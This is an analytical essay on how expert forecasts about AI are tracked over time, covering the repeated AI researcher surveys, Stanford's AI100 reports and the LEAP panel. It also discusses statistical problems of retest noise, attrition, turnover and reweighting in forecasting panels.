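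### The researchers who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had responded in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave usable answers to the same version of the question they had answered three years before. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier forecast of AI progress that had gone back to the same respondents.

| 50% chance of human-level or high-level machine intelligence by | 2016 | 2019 |
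|---|---|---|
| Full 2016 sample and new 2019 sample | 2058 | 2060 |
| The 49 matched respondents | 2062 | 2076 |

The date from the 2016 survey is 2058 here instead of 2061 because Zhang and colleagues combined the individual curves using medians, while the original analysis used means.

The date for the matched sample moved 14 years later, although the two large samples suggest no change in opinion. About three of those years would appear even if researchers' outlook had not changed, because someone who gave the same number of years in both surveys would have moved the date by that much. Chance could account for the rest, since the overall difference was not statistically significant. Answers from people asked for probabilities changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), while answers from people asked for years showed no sign of a change (p = 0.86).

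The group dates show little about how much individual researchers revised their forecasts, because large revisions in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues tested for an average change within individuals and found no significant change, but opposite revisions would cancel out in that average too.

Several explanations could reconcile the matched sample's result with the steady result for the larger samples. The newcomers of 2019 may have been more optimistic than the researchers surveyed in 2016, a composition effect that would have masked the veterans' growing doubts. A difference in wording may have masked them instead. The matched respondents answered the original question, but Zhang and colleagues asked the newcomers about an easier milestone, when machines outperform the typical paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier milestone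 should arrive sooner, so an unchanged date might conceal a drift towards later ones. It is also possible that the 49 matched respondents are too few to support any conclusion.

The forecasts for nearer milestones leave the same uncertainty. The new sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, even though the 2019 questions asked when someone would publicly achieve each milestone and the 2016 questions asked only when it would be feasible. The 41 matched respondents who answered these questions showed no significant change overall, and those asked for a number of years gave somewhat longer times, though the stricter standard in 2019 could explain this.

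The organisers of the 2022 survey planned to compare the same people over time, so they contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before. AI Impacts describes the plan but gives no results for this group, and none appear to have come out since. Grace and colleagues compare whole samples to measure the shift between 2022 and 2023, the largest recorded change in AI researchers' timelines. Without a matched sample, their comparison cannot show how many researchers changed their minds.

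### Stanford's One Hundred Year Study

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which began in 2014, appoints a new panel of experts every five years to write a report on the state of the field. The study aims to have each panel answer "the same standing questions" afresh. The third report came out in November 2026, from a panel of 12 chaired by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. According to Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that runs the study, the report covers twelve standing questions and two subjects in greater depth.

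The last two panels describe different stages in how widely people use AI. According to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils*, the 2021 report's main message was that AI had reached a turning point and its everyday applications now needed attention. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes Wooldridge's view that since 2021 general-purpose AI tools have gone from speculation to "an everyday reality, used by millions of people". The 2021 panel also warned that people were already abusing the technology. Several of the 2026 panel's main points again concern harm, and the panel notes that AI systems have found serious security flaws in code.

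The 2026 panel judges that, economically, "AI is not yet paying its way". According to Constantin, the panel reasons that investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, but the effects do not yet appear in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. Economists could have made a similar observation about computers in early 1997, before statisticians revised the productivity figures upward, so the panel's verdict may be premature even if it is right about the data.

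Change is harder to measure between two AI100 reports than between two surveys. Each panel writes a joint text, without a probability from each member, so nobody can calculate how much of a difference comes from the change of members. A more sceptical chair could alter the tone of the whole report. The conclusion that everyday use has spread is safe because other data confirm it, but a shift from optimism to doubt about the economic returns would be much less safe. A few members of the previous panel could answer the standing questions again alongside the new panel, which would show whether people who had stayed with the subject had also changed their views.

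The five-year interval also makes changes harder to date. The 2026 panel warned readers that its report would be out of date by the time they read it. Even if the panels had given dates for high-level machine intelligence, the jump found in the researcher surveys between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 would appear only as a change at some point between 2021 and 2026.

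## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and its first repeated question

Unlike AI100, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people almost every month. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to continue it for at least three years. The fourth wave opened on November 20, 2025 and the tenth on June 16, 2026, so waves in that period began about five weeks apart on average.

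Murphy and colleagues call it "the first continuous panel survey of AI experts". The claim seems fair, since the only earlier repeats they found were follow-ups of the 2016 survey of machine-learning authors, which were hardly continuous. But the panel's questions change more than its members do. Most questions in each wave are new, and the institute's published summaries report only one repeat so far. The panel has answered only once on most subjects, so nobody can yet track how its views on them change.

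### Who takes part

The institute recruited experts from four communities that policymakers would likely consult. It found computer scientists by citation counts within each age group and by top-rated papers at leading conferences. It chose economists in a similar way and also from an existing panel of prominent US economists. Industry experts had contributed to leading AI models or worked for well-funded AI companies. Policy experts were research staff at organisations such as Brookings, RAND and GovAI. Invited experts could recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations.

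| Community | People in the sampling frame | Took part from the frame | Share | Panel members by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7% | 339 |

The 339 experts each completed at least one of the first three waves. The 59 not among the 280 presumably joined mainly through recommendations. A 7% share is less than half the response rate of the one-off surveys of AI researchers, but those surveys didn't require years of monthly work.

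Murphy and colleagues correct for uneven participation by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. They weight respondents so that the sample's mix of age, gender, education, experience and other traits resembles that of the experts they first set out to reach. Two differences between invitees and respondents were large. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Weighting changes these shares to 12% and 16% and barely changes the average forecasts.

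That is reassuring about the traits the institute measured, but less so about the labs, because fewer than 30 employees represent all of them. If lab researchers who have time for a monthly survey think differently from colleagues who declined, weighting the responses cannot correct for the difference.

The panel also includes 60 of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most had shown unusual commitment in the institute's earlier studies. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

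### Questions, pay and prizes

Each wave contains five or six questions about the inputs to AI, such as investment and electricity, and about its capabilities, adoption and effects on society. Participants forecast the probability of an event for some questions and a quantity for others. They see background information, past figures where these exist, and the rule the institute will use to settle the answer. They also write a reason for each forecast. Over the first three waves, experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words, and the average expert explanation was 92 words long.

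Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 a survey. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, which works out to roughly $230 an hour. Superforecasters receive half as much per survey and spend 90 minutes on it, while members of the public receive $8 and spend 29 minutes. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to set up the panel. Paying 339 experts in full for two years would cost about $1.36 million, so the panel needs other funding or fewer active experts even before its third year.

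The institute adds prizes for accuracy, based on what statisticians call proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. With the Brier score, for instance, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% expects a penalty of

*0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21*

If the same person exaggerates and reports 100%, the expected penalty rises to 0.30. These prizes work best on questions with early answers, since the institute can't reward accuracy about 2040 until the 2040s. Murphy and colleagues therefore mix near and distant dates, and hope to learn whether people who forecast the next few years well have different views about the more distant future from other participants. Human and AI judges also award prizes for the best written reasons. The institute keeps the judging criteria secret so that participants can't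 tailor their writing to them.

The institute settles some questions with outside data and others with the panel's own later answers. Forecasts of the second kind are easy to misread. Experts had predicted what share of panelists would choose a given scenario, but *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, presented that share as the probability of the scenario. The institute corrected the post after readers objected.

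### Uncertainty and disagreement

For many quantities, participants give a median and also the values they consider 25% and 75% likely to exceed the outcome. Murphy and colleagues fit a probability curve to each expert's figures and then pool the curves. The variance of the pooled curve has two parts:

*total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean forecasts*

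Across all the panel's questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between them. An even split would arise, for example, if half the panel expected AI to assist with 10% of work hours, half expected 30%, and every expert attached a standard deviation of 10 points to their forecast. The variance within each forecast would be 100. The experts' mean forecasts would lie 10 points either side of the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them would also be 100.

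When experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist, their own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation for 2025 and 53% for 2030. The total variation also grew a great deal. The published figures imply that the standard deviation of experts' mean forecasts rose from about 3 percentage points for 2025 to about 15 for 2030, so the choice of experts matters more for distant dates.

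The experts disagree much more within professions than between them. *Introducing LEAP* reports that 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of professional groups (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, close to what chance alone would produce. Economists as a group were not noticeably more sceptical than industry staff.

When the institute repeats such questions, it could track both parts of the variance as well as the average. Shared evidence should narrow experts' ranges and bring their medians closer together. If each camp instead became surer of its own view, the ranges would narrow while the medians moved further apart, and the average forecast might not change.

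### AI's impact by 2040, asked twice

The institute had planned to start repeating questions in the panel's second year but started slightly earlier, in wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. That wave repeated the wave 1 question about AI's impact on society by 2040.

The scale is the Technological Richter Scale, which the American statistician Nate Silver modeled on the earthquake scale. It has ten levels. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for technologies of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. A "technology of the year", such as the VCR, ranks below level 7.

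Each participant spread 100% of probability over the levels. The institute summarises an answer by its expected level, which is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. Someone who gives 30% to level 7, 40% to level 8 and 30% to level 9 has an expected level of 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered in both waves:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
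|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 would result if every expert moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level, or if a fifth of them moved up a whole level and the rest did not change. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

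The forecasts of all experts, including those who answered only once, changed in the same direction. In wave 1 they gave an average chance of 63% that AI would reach at least level 8, and 32% that it would reach at least level 9. In wave 8 those figures were 70% and 35%. Most of the added probability went to level 8, and the experts were only slightly more inclined to expect something on the scale of agriculture. Nine months had also passed without AI reaching these levels, which would have lowered the chances by about a point if the experts' view of its pace had stayed the same.

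Averaging the levels treats every step as equal, although the step from agriculture to the rise of humans is surely larger than the step from the VCR to credit cards. The scale also measures the size of an impact but not its direction. A technology as important as electricity could leave people in control of companies and governments or gradually displace them. An expert who changed their mind about which was more likely would have no reason to change their answer.

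### How much of the shift could be noise

Because the same people answered twice, the steady differences between optimists and pessimists cancel out. The uncertainty in the average shift depends on how much individual revisions vary:

*standard error of the average revision = standard deviation of the revisions / √(number of people)*

The institute's summary omits the standard deviation, but it can be roughly estimated from the share of large revisions. About 26% of revisions exceed one level in either direction, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 if revisions follow a bell curve. The panel has 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 people are experts, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 for experts. For 55 superforecasters, it is about 0.12. Each group's rise is more than three times its standard error.

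This conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a good deal. The standard deviation would have to be about 1.5 levels for the experts' rise to be consistent with chance. The quarter of participants who moved by more than one level would then have had to move by nearly three, roughly the distance on the scale from credit cards to the rise of humans.

The evidence for a difference between experts and superforecasters is much weaker. Superforecasters' answers rose by 0.19 more, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.14, so chance could easily explain it. If the difference is real, superforecasters may have had more to correct. Todd (2026) judges in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts did.

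Most of the large individual revisions could be ordinary retest variation, in which people answer differently the second time without having changed their minds. If each answer differs from a person's settled view by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.63 levels, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 0.63 × √2, or about 0.9. That is enough to move 26% of people by more than one level.

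Retest variation should produce equal numbers of upward and downward revisions, and the large revisions come close to that. About 40 people (15%) rose and 29 (11%) fell. A fair coin tossed 69 times gives a split at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time. The evidence for a real rise therefore comes from the averages. A bell curve fitted to those two percentages would have a mean of only about 0.1, less than half the combined rise of the two groups. Either many people moved up by less than a level, or the large upward moves were bigger than the large downward ones.

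The same random error also causes regression to the mean, in which extreme answers tend to be followed by more moderate ones. Suppose experts' first answers have a standard deviation of one level, and random error of the size above accounts for 40% of their variance. On average, experts who first answered 9 would answer about 8.5 the second time, and those who first answered 6.5 would answer about 7. An analyst who looked only at these two groups would wrongly conclude that sceptics had become more impressed with AI and enthusiasts less impressed.

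Regression to the mean does not explain why whole groups rose. It would have raised the public's average most, since that was the lowest at the start, and lowered the experts', which was the highest. Instead, the experts' average rose and the public's rose least. The public's small change also makes a purely procedural cause less likely, since a new page layout or a different introduction would probably have affected all three groups.

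So the experts in the panel very probably raised their estimates. But this doesn't show that the rise is part of a lasting trend, because shared news makes their revisions correlated. Even a correlation of 0.1 increases the standard error from 0.06 to about 0.29, which is larger than the rise.

Participants may also have influenced one another. The institute published the wave 1 results in November 2025, five months before it repeated the question, and Murphy and colleagues expected participants to compare their forecasts with the group's. The gap between experts and superforecasters then fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Superforecasters who had read the experts' figures might have moved towards them, sensibly or not. But convergence alone would have lowered the experts' forecasts.

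The summary omits several figures that would narrow these possibilities. The standard deviation of revisions and the number of people in each group would allow better estimates of the standard errors than the rough ones above. A full table of first answers against second answers would show how much of the rise came from small revisions. The institute could also measure retest variation directly by asking a random part of the panel the same question again after two weeks, when little about AI's long-run impact would have changed.

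A third wave of the same question would help even without such a test. Real changes of mind accumulate, so answers resemble each other less as the gap between waves grows. Random error lowers the resemblance by the same amount whatever the gap. If the error is equally large each time, and real changes are unrelated to earlier views, then

*reliability = (correlation of waves 1 and 2 × correlation of waves 2 and 3) / correlation of waves 1 and 3*

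Reliability here means the share of the variance in answers that reflects settled views. If neighbouring waves correlated at 0.54 and the first and third at 0.49, reliability would be about 0.6, as in the example of the experts who answered 9 and 6.5. Two waves give only one correlation, and a low value could mean that experts changed their minds or that they answered carelessly.

### The jump in modal answers

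The institute also reports each person's modal answer, the level to which that person gave the highest probability. The share of matched experts whose modal answer was level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. This looks like a much larger change than a rise of 0.20 in the average level, partly because a mode can jump when beliefs hardly change. For example, if an expert first gave 36% to level 7 and 34% to level 8, and later gave 34% and 36%, their modal answer rose by a full level but their expected level rose by only 0.02.

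Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation for the experts' shift. Among 204 experts, 38% is about 78 people and 53% is about 108, a net gain of about 30. If none of the original 78 chose level 8 again, 186 experts would have switched into or out of the category. Random switching among that many people would typically produce a net change of about 14, less than half the actual gain. Many of the 78 probably did choose level 8 again, in which case fewer people switched and chance is even less likely to explain the gain. This calculation assumes that the published shares are unweighted.

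The shares don't show which levels the experts who switched to level 8 had chosen before. Most of them probably moved up from level 7 or below, since the average rose. Some may have moved down from levels 9 and 10. If so, the modal answers show experts converging on the comparison with electricity as well as raising their estimates.

The institute describes a "more pronounced" change among superforecasters. Their most common choice was level 7 in wave 1 (38%) and level 8 in wave 8 (43%). Because these percentages are for different levels, they show only that level 8 gained more than five points, which could be as few as three or four of the 55 people. The average is better evidence that superforecasters' answers shifted.

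### Waves since the repeat

Wave 10, which closed on July 7, 2026, appears to be the latest with published results as of early December. The published results of waves 9 and 10 include no further repeated questions. In both waves, however, participants forecast the same outcome under different assumptions about how fast AI progresses by 2030, which would make later repeats easier to interpret. In wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

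Suppose, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid, and an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The expert's overall forecast should be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. If the expert later gives rapid progress a 40% chance, the overall forecast rises to 2.6%, even though the expert thinks AI of a given ability is no more dangerous than before. A panel can distinguish this from growing alarm about the technology itself if it repeats the conditional questions, but not if it repeats only the overall one.

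The distinction matters at least as much for gradual effects. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in wave 10, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. Forecasts of global life satisfaction were nearly the same in both scenarios, so news of faster AI should hardly change them. A large revision would suggest that experts had changed their view of what AI does for people.

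The institute could usefully repeat several questions from earlier waves about slow-moving quantities. The figures below are the median expert's forecasts from the first four waves. The hiring forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Quantity | Starting figure | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours that generative AI assists | 4.1% | 18% | – |
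| US electricity used for AI | 1% | 7% | 12% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| New hires at 15 top technology companies with up to a year's experience | 7% | about 7% | 7.8% |

These questions suit the study of gradual change better than a comparison with electricity does, because published data can show whether a revision came before or after a change. The companionship figure concerns who people turn to for support, and the hiring figure concerns whether young people can still enter a profession.

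When experts forecast AI-assisted work hours, they saw a baseline of 2% from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range whose midpoint is 4.1%. If the institute repeats the question with the higher baseline, experts may raise their forecasts because the baseline changed. To measure that effect, the institute could show half of the experts the old baseline and half the new one.

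The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun to track forecasts of catastrophic risks without human panelists. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes as a dashboard of probabilities from a group of leading AI models. Models can answer the same question every day, so the dashboard can follow changes in close to real time, which a monthly panel can't. But composition effects can still occur when the institute replaces a model with its successor.

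## How dropout and replacement change the record

Human panels also change members, usually a few at a time. Survey researchers call the loss of members attrition, and turnover includes both attrition and the arrival of new members. Either can move a panel's average even when nobody has changed their mind, and the size of the effect depends largely on why people leave.

### Why people leave

When experts leave for reasons unrelated to their forecasts, such as illness, the panel's average becomes less precise but doesn't shift systematically in either direction. Suppose 108 of 339 experts leave at random, and the group's forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average forecast of those who remain will typically differ from the original average by about 0.6 percentage points.

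Dropout distorts the record more when sceptics and enthusiasts leave at different rates. If the 108 experts who left, 32% of the panel, gave forecasts 10 points lower than those who stayed, their departure raises the average by 3.2 points. A larger panel would reduce random error but not this bias.

Opinion can affect dropout indirectly, since an expert who thinks AI is overhyped may tire of monthly questions about it. Researchers at AI companies may be too busy to answer just when their field is moving fastest, and a new employer may object to staff making forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that several LEAP members already skip questions because they have inside information, so the panel lacks forecasts from some of the people who know most.

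When inaccurate forecasters leave a panel, survivorship bias makes the remaining members look more accurate than the panel ever was. Suppose 100 people forecast yes-or-no events by tossing a coin, and everyone who gets one wrong quits. After three events, about 12 people remain, all with perfect records despite having no skill. An analyst who studied only the current members might conclude that the panel had learned from experience.

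### Turnover among economic forecasters

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has had high turnover for decades. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, examined its inflation forecasts from 1992 to 2006. On average, 34 people answered each quarterly survey. A year later, about nine of them did not answer and about ten new people did.

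In 2004 the survey's staff considered setting up an experimental panel of people who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but found that nobody had. A member who answered one survey had an 83% chance of answering the next, and at that rate only 2% would answer 22 in a row, which is less than one person out of 34. After a missed survey, the chance fell to 50%, so organisers have good reason to contact people as soon as they miss one.

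Retention varies a good deal among other business surveys. Engelberg and colleagues report a yearly retention rate of 85 to 90% for the World Economic Survey, run by the research network CESifo. In a British survey of small and medium-sized firms, only 26% of those who took part in at least one of three rounds in 2009 took part in all three.

Delphi studies can lose many of their participants within a few months. Typical health studies and the large Delphi on AI risks lost about a fifth, and the three-round arm of the newborn-care trial lost nearly half.

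Engelberg and colleagues measured the distortion in the economic survey by comparing the change in the whole panel's answers with the change among people who answered both times. The two changes were almost identical for the central inflation forecast, but they sometimes went in opposite directions for forecasters' uncertainty, measured by the width of the range each considered likely. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, the whole panel seemed to become less certain about inflation, while those who answered both times became more certain.

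The likely reason is that forecasters differ more persistently in confidence than in what they expect. The correlation between a forecaster's uncertainty in one survey and their uncertainty four years later was 0.55, hardly lower than after one year (0.59). For central forecasts, the correlation fell from 0.48 after one year to 0.11 after four. When a habitually cautious forecaster replaces a confident one, the panel's average uncertainty rises and stays higher. Experts' views on the long-run impact of AI may persist more like this confidence than like inflation forecasts, since many of the experts belong to established camps. If so, turnover could distort an AI panel more than it distorted the inflation averages.

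But turnover is not always a good explanation for a large change. In February 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia reported that forecasters expected growth of 0.7% in the current quarter, down from 2.2% three months earlier. Fifty people had answered the new survey and 48 the previous one, but only 42 had answered both. Engelberg and colleagues warn that turnover could account for an unknown part of the fall. Rough arithmetic suggests that part was small. If the headline figures were averages and the 42 had not changed their forecasts, the six who left and the eight who joined would have needed implausible forecasts, such as growth of about 7% and a contraction of 3.6% respectively.

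Smaller revisions are more vulnerable to changes in membership. In early 2007 the bank noted that the panel's long-run inflation forecast had fallen partly because new members expected lower inflation than the rest. Analysts can't easily correct for this, because neither the bank nor Engelberg and colleagues know why people skip surveys. The bank's staff guess that workload and vacations are among the reasons. In the version of their paper published in 2011, Engelberg and colleagues advise against using the panel's average to track change unless analysts know what determines its membership.

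### Whether poor forecasters leave

Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, looked for survivorship bias in the same survey by testing whether forecasters with poor records were more likely to leave. Among people who had made at least ten forecasts, accuracy predicted departure for only a few of the economic variables, and in those cases the more accurate forecasters were often more likely to leave. Long-standing members were less likely to leave, whatever their accuracy.

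This result is more reassuring about experienced members than about new ones. Ten quarterly forecasts take at least two and a half years, so the test leaves out anyone who made a bad start and quit within a year or two.

When panelists come and go, it is also harder to tell whose forecasts deserve the most weight. Statistical methods for weighting forecasters depend on how the forecasters' errors are related, which can be estimated only from periods in which the same people answered. Capistrán and Timmermann simulated a panel with the survey's real pattern of absences. In about a third of periods, no usable group had a long enough shared record, so the methods defaulted to a simple average.

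With the survey's actual forecasts of 14 economic variables, weights estimated by regression did worse than the simple average throughout. A modest correction did better. It keeps the simple average but adjusts it for its own past bias:

*corrected forecast = a + b × average forecast*

Here *a* and *b* are estimated by comparing earlier averages with actual outcomes. When Capistrán and Timmermann applied the correction only where it clearly improved the fit, it beat the simple average for close to half of the variables. The correction requires past outcomes, but it doesn't require any panelist to have stayed for long.

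LEAP's organisers face a similar difficulty because they can compare members' near-term accuracy with their long-term views only if enough of the same people remain until the near-term questions have answers.

### The AI panel's losses

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% from wave 1 to wave 2, and by a further 4% from wave 2 to wave 3. This pattern suggests that many people tried the survey once and decided not to continue. Between waves 2 and 3, completions fell most among policy researchers (7.2%) and least among economists (1.7%).

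The published counts differ slightly. Only 339 experts completed at least one of the first three waves, so a 23% fall would leave at most 261 in wave 2. But LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277, perhaps because it includes incomplete surveys. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) give a later count in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for which they asked LEAP's panelists some of the study's questions in February 2026.

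| Group | Completed any of waves 1–3 | Wave 2 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 51 |
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 54 |
| Industry and policy experts | 195 | 154 | 126 |
| All experts | 339 | 277 | 231 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 55 |
| Public | about 1,400 | 1,022 | 706 |

By February the number of experts was 32% below the original total. The decline since wave 2 averaged about 4% a wave, the same as between waves 2 and 3. If that rate continued, just over a quarter of the wave 2 experts would still be answering three years later. These figures compare total numbers of experts, so they understate the loss of original members if any of the 231 joined late.

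Few superforecasters have left the panel, while half of the public participants have. If the two groups' averages diverge over the next few years, this difference in dropout may be part of the reason. The mix of experts has changed less, with economists rising from 20% to 23% of the experts. LEAP's weights cancel that change because they always give each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight. They can't correct for changes within a profession, as would happen if the more sceptical economists left.

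### What reweighting can correct

The weights mainly correct for differences in who agreed to join. To cut the share of people with ties to effective altruism from 28% to the 14% found among invitees, the institute would give each of them a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of about 1.2. Staff of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees, so each would get a weight of 2.25. Raking adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until the weighted panel matches the invitees on all of these traits.

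Both gaps between respondents and invitees arose before the first forecast. If they stay the same size, they can bias every wave's average by a similar amount and still leave the change between waves nearly correct. Dropout is a bigger problem for a record of change because it alters the bias from one wave to the next.

Murphy and colleagues measured how much reweighting changed each median forecast in the first three waves, in standard deviations of the forecasts. For experts, the typical change was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. In every wave, the middle half of the changes lay between −0.09 and +0.01.

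Small effects are partly a matter of arithmetic. Reweighting one trait changes an average by

*change in the group's share × difference between the group and everyone else*

Even if people with ties to effective altruism gave forecasts 20 points higher than other experts, cutting their share from 28% to 14% would lower the average by only 2.8 points. The small effects therefore show that the measured traits matter little, but not that the experts who declined would have given the same forecasts. Suppose 70% of respondents but only 40% of invitees are enthusiastic about AI, a trait the institute couldn't measure before inviting people. If enthusiasts' forecasts are 20 points higher, the average is 6 points too high, and weighting by age or education may hardly change it. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they used for weighting may not capture all the variation in opinion.

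Dropout also makes the weights less reliable. If half of the lab employees left and everyone else stayed, each remaining lab employee would have to count more than four times. One person's unusual answers in a bad week could then move the result for the whole group.

The targets are also based on the list of experts the institute first set out to invite in 2025. It identified the leading labs partly from data on AI models it consulted in November 2024. If the targets stay fixed, a panel in 2028 will still resemble the experts of 2025. That works for following one population over time, but not for reporting what the field thinks in 2028, when some of the leading companies may be new.

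Members also grow older while the targets stay the same. The institute wants 16% of the weighted panel to be under 30. If it used current ages in every wave, a member's thirtieth birthday would change everyone's weights slightly. Using each person's age at the start avoids this.

### A fresh sample as an outside check

Organisers can test for distortion with a refreshment sample, a group of new members recruited in the same way as the original ones. If newcomers and long-standing members answer the same question differently at the same time, dropout has changed the panel, the field has changed since the first recruitment, or taking part has changed the members.

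The study by Karger and colleagues can serve as a rough substitute. They surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about AI's effects on the US economy, and found many of them through the same kinds of sources as LEAP, including citation rankings, conferences and think tanks. The check is not fully independent, since the two projects share an institute and several researchers.

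Both groups estimated the chance of slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks. The table compares the median probabilities for that scenario with the net loss of LEAP members by February 2026.

| Group | Economic study | LEAP | LEAP members lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 21% |
| Industry and policy experts | 15% | 23% | 35% |
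| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 8% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 50% |

Dropout is a poor explanation for the whole pattern of differences between LEAP and the economic study. LEAP's experts did rate rapid progress as more likely than the study's experts did, as they would if sceptics had been dropping out. But LEAP's superforecasters had lost only 8% of their number and still differed from their counterparts in the study, while its public panel had lost half and gave almost the same answer as the study's public. The contrast was clearer for slow progress, to which superforecasters gave a median of 26% in LEAP and 40.5% in the economic study, while the public gave 28% and 30%.

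Timing may explain some of the difference. LEAP's members answered between February 9 and March 2, 2026, but the economic study had been collecting answers since October, so some of its participants had seen four months less of AI progress. The two projects may also have attracted different people from the start, or months of regular forecasting may have changed how LEAP's members answer. A proper refreshment sample would remove the difference in timing, but Karger and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of timing from these other possible effects.

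The samples agreed much more closely on what would follow from rapid progress. Under that scenario, the median economist expected annual growth in 2030 of 3.3% in the economic study and 3.0% in LEAP. Economists in both samples also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth in 2050. Forecasts that assumed nothing about AI progress agreed too, at 2.5% growth in 2030. These forecasts could easily match even though the samples disagreed about AI, because moving 10 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth.

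Pooling the professions would have given a misleading comparison. For growth under rapid progress, the median of all experts was higher in LEAP (4.0%) than in the economic study (3.5%), although LEAP's economists gave a lower figure than the economists in the economic study. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the economic study and 23% in LEAP. LEAP also had 51 computer scientists, whose median was 5%, while the economic study had none.

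### Correcting the record

The simplest correction is to use only the matched sample. Organisers can improve on it by estimating each person's chance of staying and weighting those who stayed by one divided by that chance, which gives extra weight to the kinds of people who tend to leave.

Suppose a panel has 50 optimists, who put the chance of some development at 60%, and 50 sceptics, who put it at 20%. A year later the optimists have moved to 65% and the sceptics are still at 20%, but only 45 optimists and 30 sceptics return. To correct for the dropout, each returning optimist gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each returning sceptic 1/0.6.

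| Method | First wave | Second wave | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered each wave | 40% | 47% | +7 points |
| Matched sample | 44% | 47% | +3 points |
| Matched sample, weighted for staying | 40% | 42.5% | +2.5 points |
| The original 100, if all had returned | 40% | 42.5% | +2.5 points |

The matched sample removes most of the error, but it still gives too much influence to optimists, who are the ones who changed their minds. The weights remove the rest because they use people's first forecasts. An organiser can't weight for experts who never joined in this way, since nobody knows what they would have forecast. But LEAP has forecasts and written reasons from everyone who left after the first wave, and these are probably better guides to opinion than age or education.

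The weights work only if the sceptics who left resemble those who stayed. If the 20 missing sceptics left because they took jobs at AI companies, and they now also say 65%, the true change is 11.5 points, and neither correction would give an estimate close to that.

Matched samples also shrink as a record gets longer, as the economic survey's empty experimental panel shows. An analyst can instead match people between each pair of neighbouring waves and add up the changes. This keeps many more people, but it misses revisions they make while absent. If someone answers 30%, skips a wave and then answers 50%, neither pair of waves includes the rise.

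### Worst-case bounds

When nobody knows why people left, an analyst can work out how much the missing answers could possibly matter. Suppose 70 of 100 experts return for the second wave, and 40% of them agree with a statement. That is 28 people. If none of the 30 missing experts agree, the share among the original 100 is 28%. If all of them agree, it is 58%. In general, with *r* the share who return and *a* the share of those who agree,

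*lowest possible share = r × a*

*highest possible share = r × a + (1 − r)*

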